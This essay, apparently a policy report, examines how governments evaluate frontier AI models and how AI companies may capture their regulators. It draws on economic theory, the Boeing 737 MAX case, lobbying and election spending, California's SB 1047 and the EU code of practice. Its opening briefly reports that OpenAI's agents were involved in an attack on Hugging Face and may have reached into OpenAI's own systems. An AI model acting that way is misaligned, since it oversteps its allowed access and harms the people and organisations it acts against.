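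Testing also takes a lot of computing power, especially for agents that work for hours or in large teams. After the attack on Hugging Face, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. They worked unpaid, without some of the relevant files, and used $400,000 in credits from OpenAI to run its models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said it was still unclear how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems.

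At that price, 25 such investigations would use up CAISSI's entire annual budget. The cost of running a model of a given ability keeps falling, which should help, but evaluators mostly want to test the newest and most expensive models. A government could buy its own computing power or require companies to supply it without conditions. Until it does, how thorough an investigation can be may depend on the computing power that the company under investigation agrees to provide.

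etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the European Commission is building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models, so that it does not have to rely only on what companies say. Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

### The first questions from Brussels

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

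The safety questions covered how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how companies monitor them after release, according to Mondaq. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined the office's informal talks. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

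Officials can check compliance with the copyright requests fairly easily, because they can see whether a summary exists, but the safety answers take more skill to judge. Virkkunen said that models had become so advanced that they were increasingly hard to assess, and that doing so took expertise and enough time. The Commission therefore sent the companies guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The guidance gives officials something to compare the answers with, and might stop companies from choosing whichever kind of evaluation makes them look best.

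The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request to state what information the Commission wants, why and by when. This protects companies from speculative requests, but officials need some idea of what exists before they can ask for it. They could not ask by name for the results of an internal test they had never heard of. They could ask for all tests of a certain kind, but someone would then have to read them. If the answers are not good enough, the office can evaluate the model itself.

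Outsiders can help the office decide what to ask. The Act's scientific panel can ask the Commission to seek particular information. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer, and employees can report through a whistleblower channel. Such tips are valuable to a small agency because they come from people who already understand the system and can tell officials where to look.

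However, a single round of letters is a slow way to learn about a company. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* examines supervision, in which a regulator's staff have the power to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. Other industries already use this arrangement, and the article argues that supervisors often work effectively even when few people oversee them. Officials would get to know a company over years and be better placed to notice when its answers changed.

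### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work, because they know the designs best. From 2009, Boeing selected which of its employees did this work, and they reported to Boeing managers. There were about 1,500 of them, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

Boeing built the 737 MAX as an update of an older aircraft, with larger engines that changed how it handled. To make it feel like the earlier version, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. Boeing wanted to avoid a requirement for new simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators imposed one.

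Boeing then extended MCAS to low-speed flight, let it move the tail about four times as far as originally planned, and allowed a single sensor to trigger it. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of the low-speed extension in time, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the system on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

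An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, described pressure on the engineers acting for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

Delegation alone does not explain the failure. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades while flying became much safer. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA also made a bad decision with information it had. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Congress kept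 delegation in its 2020 reform, but required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say over which of their employees could act on its behalf.

AI regulators rely on companies even more heavily than the FAA relied on Boeing. Developers design the tests for their models, run most of them and report the results, and no government employee approves the engineers who do this work. Aeronautical engineering is taught in universities and practised at many companies, so the FAA could in principle hire enough engineers to check Boeing's work. But much of the practical knowledge about training frontier models exists only inside a few developers. An agency that depends on them for that knowledge may also come to see the risks as they do, which is one way capture begins.

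### How Britain hired its experts

UK AISI is the best evidence against pessimism about government expertise. The British government set it up in 2023, and by August 2025 it had about 250 staff, including about 90 in technical roles, according to Transformer. Many recruits took a pay cut to join. The staff included Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI.

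Britain managed this partly by freeing the institute from much of the normal bureaucracy. The institute can pay more than a typical civil service salary and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It started with £100 million. Its London location also helped, since many AI researchers already lived there. At least two people left the EU's AI Office for the institute in 2025.

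This suggests that much of the EU's staffing problem comes from its own hiring rules, which it could change. Governments don't need to match what companies pay, because some experts will accept less for work they think is important. Those experts still need a reasonable salary, a quick hiring decision and colleagues who understand the subject. The United States could presumably do the same, since it has a far larger pool of AI researchers and spends about an eighth as much on the equivalent agency.

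The institute's record is harder to assess than its recruitment. It received early access to Mythos, which suggests that Anthropic valued its testers. But developers cooperate with it voluntarily. The institute cannot force a company to share a model, and it cannot stop a release if its testers find something alarming. Strict confidentiality agreements also limit what staff can say publicly about the models they test, although many are privately worried and want governments to do more.

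Mint's columnist wants Britain to give the institute real authority. The institute could then act on the dangers it finds, but companies might become less open with it. A developer may show its unreleased model to friendly experts because they can't punish the company for what they find. If they could block a release, the company's lawyers would probably want to decide what they saw, and the institute would then need legal powers to get what it now gets by asking.

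## How an industry comes to control its regulator

An agency that can block a frontier model's release can cost the developer billions of dollars, so the developer has good reason to try to influence the agency and the people who write its rules. When industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest, the result is called regulatory capture. Economists and political scientists developed the theory by studying older industries such as railways, airlines and trucking.

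### Why five companies can outweigh 300 million people

Suppose lawmakers are choosing between a strict rule for AI developers and a weak one. The weak rule would be worth $10 billion to five firms, or $2 billion each, and would cost 300 million people $20 billion, or about $67 each. The country as a whole would lose $10 billion.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why a small group with a lot at stake often out-lobbies a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a weak rule would be worth $2 billion to each of five firms and would cost each citizen up to $67. A $100 million lobbying campaign would raise the rule's chances by 10 percentage points. A firm that paid for the whole campaign would gain $200 million on average, so it would come out ahead even if the other four contributed nothing. A citizen who spends an evening writing to lawmakers can save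 $67 at most. If the letter has one chance in a million of changing the result, it is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to that citizen.

If each citizen gave a dollar, they would raise $300 million and could outspend the firms. But the strict rule would protect everyone, including people who gave nothing, so nobody has a selfish reason to give.

Each firm has much less reason to pay for a campaign when more firms share the gain. If 100 firms shared the same $10 billion, each would stand to gain $100 million, and a firm that paid for the whole campaign itself would get back only $10 million on average. Unequal stakes help a group to act, because the member with the most to gain may pay for everyone. If one of the five AI firms stood to gain $7 billion and the others $750 million each, only that firm would find the campaign worth its cost.

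Large groups can organise if they offer their members a separate benefit. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, gives the example of farm organisations, which collect dues through their linked cooperatives and insurance companies. Consumers have nothing similar in any major country. Frontier AI fits the theory well, with a few companies on one side and nearly everybody else on the other. Olson thought altruism was usually too rare to change the outcome. That seems too pessimistic, since people do give time and money to causes that will never benefit them.

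### Regulation as something industries buy

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests. Governments can coerce people in ways companies cannot, and Stigler listed four benefits an industry can seek from that power: subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. Limits on new competitors are often worth more than cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who want a share. In return, the industry offers political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and jobs for party workers.

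Trucking was one of Stigler's examples. By the early 1930s, trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Nationally, limits tended to be stricter where railway journeys were short, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. This pattern suggests that both the railways and the farmers had influence.

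Stigler had weaker evidence for his general claim. When he tested it on occupational licensing, from barbers to veterinarians, over half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. An essay in ProMarket fifty years later says that his most famous line is overstated. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

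Stigler's account also left little room for industries to lose. By the 1970s some consumer groups had become powerful, which led economists to a broader view, according to Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. In 1976 Sam Peltzman modelled a regulator who wants political support from both sides. The regulator sets a price $p$, which gives the industry a profit $\pi(p)$. Support $M(p,\pi)$ rises with the profit and falls with the price. The regulator raises the price until

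$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial \pi}\,\pi'(p) = -\frac{\partial M}{\partial p}.$$

The regulator weighs the support that a slightly higher price gains from the industry against the support it loses among voters. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so a small cut from that price costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases voters. The regulator therefore sets the price below the one the industry most wants.

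The same reasoning applies to how strict an AI rule is. After a widely reported accident, voters care more about its strictness, and an official looking for support would tighten it. The industry might still get what it wants on technical details that few voters notice.

### What the legislature cannot see

Legislators who dislike an agency's decisions can cut its budget or change its powers, so a captured agency needs some protection from them. In the model presented in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991), Congress's ignorance provides that protection. Congress regulates a firm without knowing its true costs, and an agency investigates and sometimes discovers them. The agency can hide evidence but cannot forge it, and if it reports that it found nothing, Congress cannot tell whether that is true. When the agency hides evidence that a firm's costs are low,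 the firm can pass as a high-cost one and keep the extra profit.

Let $R$ be what the firm gains from the agency's silence. The firm can share this gain with officials, but giving them a dollar's worth of benefit costs it $1+\lambda$ dollars, because secret payments are risky and an expensive dinner is worth less to an official than the same amount in cash. Congress can keep the officials honest with a reward $w$ for revealing what they know, provided that

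$$w \geq \frac{R}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose that government testers find a dangerous ability in a new model, and that reporting it would cause a delay costing the developer $100 million. If $\lambda = 1$, the developer could offer the testers favours worth up to $50 million. A government is unlikely to match that with bonuses, but it could make favours harder to deliver by limiting gifts and later jobs. If these limits raised $\lambda$ to 9, the developer could offer at most $10 million.

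A government can also reduce $R$. In the model, Congress weakens the firm's incentives to cut costs, accepting some waste so that less profit depends on the agency's report. Similarly, an AI law might impose a fixed pause after a bad test instead of an indefinite ban. The developer would then gain less from silence, though the law would protect the public less.

An industry gains from its regulator's silence only when the agency has found evidence that Congress cannot see for itself. Hiring better testers narrows the expertise gap between officials and developers, but it also gives developers more reason to influence the testers unless someone outside the agency can check the testers' findings.

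Adding a rival interest group does not always offset the industry's influence. In the 1988 version, Laffont and Tirole consider people who live near a polluting plant and want it to produce less. When Congress is poorly informed, it orders less output from a high-cost plant, so the neighbours sometimes gain when the agency stays silent about the plant's costs, just as the firm does when its costs are low. Better-organised neighbours can then leave the firm with more profit. This result assumes that Congress cannot shut the plant down.

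The model also assumes that Congress wants what is best for the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. Better information would do less good if lawmakers depended on the industry for campaign money.

### Influence without bribes

Bribes are uncommon. Laffont and Tirole think the hope of a later job matters more, along with friendships and the industry's willingness not to criticise an agency in public. A job can even work better than a secret payment. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that a company that openly hires former regulators shows current ones that it rewards leniency.

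For example, an official who earns $150,000 a year might be able to earn $1 million a year at an AI company. If a reputation for strictness lowered the chance of getting that job by 20 percentage points, and the job would last five years, strictness would cost the official $850,000 on average, which is more than five years of government pay. The official would have this incentive to be lenient even if nobody at the company mentioned a deal.

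The prospect of a job in industry could also encourage regulators to look harder for problems, since a company might want to hire the tester who found a flaw that everyone else had missed. And a complete ban on moving to industry would discourage experts from working in government. De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually more efficient to make permission to move depend on what the regulator reported. Under one such rule, an official who had exposed a problem at a company could join it immediately, while one who had cleared the company would have to wait.

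Officials can also come to favour an industry without wanting anything from it. If only developers know how long a safety test takes or what a safeguard costs, their estimates become the starting point for new rules. Companies can send an agency more material than it can read. If ten developers each file 2,000 pages, an official who carefully reads 50 pages a day needs 400 working days. By then the companies may have replaced the models that the pages describe.

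Background and status also influence officials, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues explain in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). An official who trained in the same laboratories as a company's researchers may share their assumptions about which risks are serious. The official may also trust a famous scientist over a consumer group whose argument is just as good. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It is hard to detect because officials may believe they reached their views independently.

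### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

Many people who talk about capture in AI mean Stigler's version, in which established companies use strict rules to keep out rivals. The usual example is a licence to train frontier models. Suppose the tests and paperwork for a licence cost $50 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. If the licensing requirement kept out two start-ups that would each have taken $100 million of the large company's profit, the large company would be $150 million better off, even after paying for its own licence.

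The licence may still be a good rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) notes that drug approval and the bank rules that followed the financial crisis also burden small firms more, even though their purpose is safety. The details of a licence can help show whether it serves safety or protects established firms. A requirement to test each model for dangerous abilities has an obvious connection to safety, whereas requiring applicants to have five years' experience would shut out newcomers however safe their models were.

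Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term "corrosive capture" for influence that weakens rules, prevents their enforcement or removes them. They think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned this kind. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

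Companies probably find it easier to agree on weaker rules than on stricter ones, because lower costs can benefit all of them, while stricter rules can create a barrier to entry that helps some firms at the expense of others. But whether a policy weakens or tightens the rules does not show the motive behind it.

| Policy | How it could serve the industry | How it could serve the public |
|---|---|---|
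| A licence to train frontier models | Keeps out rivals that cannot afford one | Lets officials stop a dangerous model before it exists |
| Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Remove a cheap substitute for paid services | Reduce misuse of models that nobody can recall |
| A higher compute threshold | Frees some companies from safety duties | Lets a small agency concentrate on the most capable models |
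| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Removes strict state rules without replacing them | Gives everyone one strong and clear standard |

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule costs $5 billion and prevents $20 billion of harm, for a net benefit of $15 billion. If industry pressure weakens enforcement so that the rule prevents only $12 billion of harm, the public still gains $7 billion. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If the rule prevents only $3 billion of harm, the public loses $2 billion, and the capture is strong. Stigler's followers have often treated any sign of capture as a reason to deregulate. But repealing the rule under weak capture would lose the remaining $7 billion of benefit, and where companies have weakened a rule, restoring its strength may be the better remedy.

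### How to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars often infer capture from the fact that a company benefited. Nearly every rule makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They propose that a claim of capture should show three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
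- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

If a bill required outside experts to test frontier models but the final law let developers test their own, a critic alleging capture would first have to explain why outside tests serve the public better. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests deriving the public interest from laws the legislature has already passed. That works less well for AI, where lawmakers are often still arguing about what the first law should aim to do.

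The critic would next compare the drafts to find when the requirement disappeared. Emails might show that a developer asked for the change, but lawmakers could have made it anyway because there were too few qualified testers. The case for capture would be stronger if the sponsors had defended outside testing until they met the company and nothing else had changed in the meantime.

A letter from 1892 shows how easily people skip this last step. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, because he expected the commission to grow more sympathetic to the railways over time. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that Olney made the prediction. They think American airline regulation comes closest to meeting their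 standard, but that even there the evidence that the industry caused the shift is incomplete.

The Boeing 737 MAX would be a difficult case too. The law clearly aimed to make aircraft safe, and Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. But Carpenter and Moss call regulation captured only if it is turned away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", and a single decision based on deception looks more like fraud. Boeing's managers also put pressure on engineers who were acting for the FAA, which might be better evidence of capture if it changed the FAA's decisions over several years.

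Their standard will miss some real capture, as they acknowledge, because companies rarely write down an intention to harm the public. It also excludes shared assumptions that nobody deliberately spread, even if the resulting policy is just as harmful. But a looser standard would make an accusation of capture nearly meaningless, because anyone who disliked an AI law could call it captured, whether they thought it too strict or too weak.

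A company can influence its regulator without capturing it, because companies are sometimes right. If a developer shows officials that a required test misses most dangerous behaviour, and the officials replace it with a better one, the developer has changed the policy and the public has gained. Reiss (2014) argues that calling every close relationship "capture" hides such benefits. Industry often has information that nobody else has, and companies share it more readily with a friendly regulator. A bad rule isn't proof of capture either, since officials can make mistakes on their own.

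Governments can take precautions against capture without first proving it has happened. They could disclose officials' meetings with companies and publish the drafts those companies send. Companies could still give legitimate advice, and outsiders could compare what a company asked for with what it got.

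## Evidence of industry influence on AI law

AI companies openly try to influence the laws that apply to them. It is harder to tell whether they have captured any of those laws, because much of the lobbying is private and most of the laws are only a year or two old. The evidence so far comes from interviews, news reports, comments sent to regulators and records of political spending.

### What policy experts saw

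In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, most of them in the United States. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered in AI.

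Agenda-setting, which means steering what officials argue about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For instance, a company might warn lawmakers that regulation would give China the lead, or offer its own safety policy as the template for a law. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which researchers who depend on a company's money or computing power may study the questions that suit the company. Nine covered information management, in which companies choose what officials are told. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

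Most of the experts feared weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and one of the three thought the idea made no sense when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

Most interviewees also thought that the industry had not yet captured US policy. This is only mildly reassuring, because the US had very little AI policy in early 2024. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might not have agreed on what a captured policy would look like.

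The sample is small, and the list may have prompted some of the answers, but some of the stories are specific. Microsoft hired a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was later the only company with two representatives at the first AI forum Schumer organised. Cédric O, a former French minister with a record of criticising the technology industry, joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered Mistral. These cases show access to policymakers, but they don't show that it changed policy. The final Act still covered general-purpose models, though it exempted open-source ones from some of the duties.

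### Counting influence in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to count such tactics in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to exaggerating what a technology can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, and appeals to the national interest, such as winning the AI race, were also among the most frequent.

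The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Birhane and colleagues took 25 articles from a collection that experts had compiled on this subject, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The categories also left room for judgement. Two people labelled each article separately and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They settled the rest by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on.

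A news story reporting that a company had lobbied a minister could count as one of the 249 instances even if the minister ignored the company. Birhane and colleagues state that the study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether these tactics change regulation. They still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than the count supports.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

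Companies could also overwhelm an agency with technical material. Researchers can look for this directly, because US agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments on proposed rules, and they publish most of the comments they receive.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They left out comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns. They counted the sources each comment cited, reasoning that a company trying to win with superior information would cite many sources.

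In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so firms may leave the legal argument to their associations.

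About half the business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups cited their own at similar rates. Just 38 organisations of various kinds made 55% of all self-citations.

Tran and colleagues find little sign that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That seems right, but estimates that only developers can supply may influence regulators without being cited, and a citation count would miss this. The study also could not measure whether the comments affected the regulators, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. A company that can meet privately with a senior official may not put its best arguments in a public comment.

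### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. That total covers all their lobbying, including on subjects such as child safety that have little to do with frontier AI. Six of the companies together paid for 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress.

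Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Nvidia used a different accounting method from Anthropic and OpenAI, so its figure is not exactly comparable with theirs.

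These sums are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $8.4 million a year on lobbying, which is less than a thousandth of 1% of a valuation close to $1 trillion. Lack of money probably does not limit the companies' influence, and doubling a company's lobbying budget would not necessarily double its influence.

It is also hard to tell from the filings what a company wanted. OpenAI listed cybersecurity tests for advanced models and frameworks for safety oversight among its lobbying subjects, but a US lobbying report does not have to include the company's position on them, so companies with opposite aims could file nearly identical reports.

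Some industry leaders also have access to government that lobbying budgets do not measure. Issue One notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI.

### The 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their leaders put much more money into elections. Most of it went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations to super PACs and similar groups by late September. The total includes money from donors who opposed each other.

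The two main networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stricter safeguards. The figures in the table come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety rules |
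| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | About $8 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of that network, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's donations on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million without that restriction. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state AI laws.

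Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought this had backfired, because Bores was far from leading the race at the time and the attack brought him publicity.

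Bores lost in June even though Public First had spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future had spent opposing him. Leading the Future could call his loss a success, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an obvious ally. The attack may have worked better as a warning. A legislator elsewhere who saw $8 million spent against a colleague might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that decision would not show up in election results.

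Both networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest spending on such a race was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Graham lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). President Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

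The Democrats won both houses of Congress that night, so Graham's defeat was part of a national swing and AI money was not its only cause. Leading the Future's record of 41 wins in 48 races is also weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. The group may have been paying for their goodwill, which will only become visible when Congress votes on AI bills.

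Public opinion made the money less effective. In an NBC exit poll reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

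### California's SB 1047

A single decision shows more about industry influence than totals can. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener for models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer that broke these rules if its model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

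Companies took different positions on the bill. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a planned state office for frontier models and to bar the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. The following month, lawmakers removed the office and limited most such lawsuits to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it.

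Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. This was not the companies' main complaint, but twelve days earlier he had told a technology conference that the bill might have a chilling effect on open-source developers, an argument Meta had been making for months.

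Carpenter and Moss would first ask for a specific account of the public interest. The strongest candidate is the bill itself, which both houses had passed by wide margins. But it never became law, and people outside the industry disagreed about it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Li's start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz. That doesn't make her objections wrong, but it shows how hard it is to separate independent advice from the industry's.

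The veto clearly meets the second part of the test, a shift in policy towards the industry, since it left frontier developers in California without any of the planned duties. The case falls short on the third part, which is whether the industry caused that shift. The companies asked for a veto, but so did Pelosi, and the governor, who had national ambitions, had his own reasons to avoid a fight with the state's richest industry.

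Newsom's stated reason for the veto is less convincing because he signed SB 53 a year later. That law has the same compute threshold and places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so he apparently did not object to a law aimed at the biggest developers. However, SB 53 is much milder and mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also followed a report by experts Newsom had appointed, whose leaders included Li.

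On current evidence, the veto therefore fails the test, although industry influence is a plausible explanation. Records of what the companies told the governor's office, and when, could settle the question. There is better evidence that industry influence caused the August amendments, because Anthropic asked for particular changes in writing and lawmakers made several of them. But it is unclear whether those changes harmed the public. Without the power to sue early, the state would have had to wait for a disaster or the threat of one, but the changes also won over a leading developer and made the bill easier to pass.

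### The EU's code of practice

In the European case, the public interest is easier to identify, but the cause is harder to trace. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote the code of practice in several drafts between September 2024 and July 2025, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations could comment. The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the experts, and campaign groups complained that they had no comparable access.

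Google and Meta objected that the drafts went beyond the Act, particularly on outside testing and copyright. Civil society groups wanted the code to cover more risks, including discrimination. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks developers could choose to consider. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who said the drafters had diluted the text at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

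The Act names the protection of fundamental rights as one of its purposes, so legislators have already put this public interest into law. The March draft moved away from it, but there was also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and a small, cheap model can discriminate too. The final code partly reversed the change. Developers must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but they largely decide for themselves whether such a risk is systemic.

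There is no public evidence that a company's request caused the change on discrimination. The companies also lost on points they had fought hard over, since the final code still calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions, and still has a chapter on copyright. Companies would presumably have been happier with a captured code, but Meta refused to sign this one and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

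The companies' separate workshops are a concern because the experts heard more from the firms that the code would bind than from anyone else. This is evidence of unequal access, and some weakening of the code followed. Without proof that the access caused the weakening, the evidence does not meet the test.

Companies had more success with a different request. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the main parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused at first, then in November proposed the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules. The Commission had its own reason for the delay, because the technical standards were late, but the delay fits the companies' request more closely than anything in the final code does.

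### Why companies ask for rules

In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body to oversee AI developers, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. But Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Industry leaders are divided on this question, so there is no single industry position that policymakers could be captured by.

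AI companies may call for regulation because their leaders are worried. Many of these leaders have warned for years that their technology could be catastrophic, and a company that fears an accident by a careless rival has good reason to want rules that bind everyone. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies could sincerely put public safety first. Anthropic's costly support for a movement that wants to restrict its own product also suggests sincere concern.

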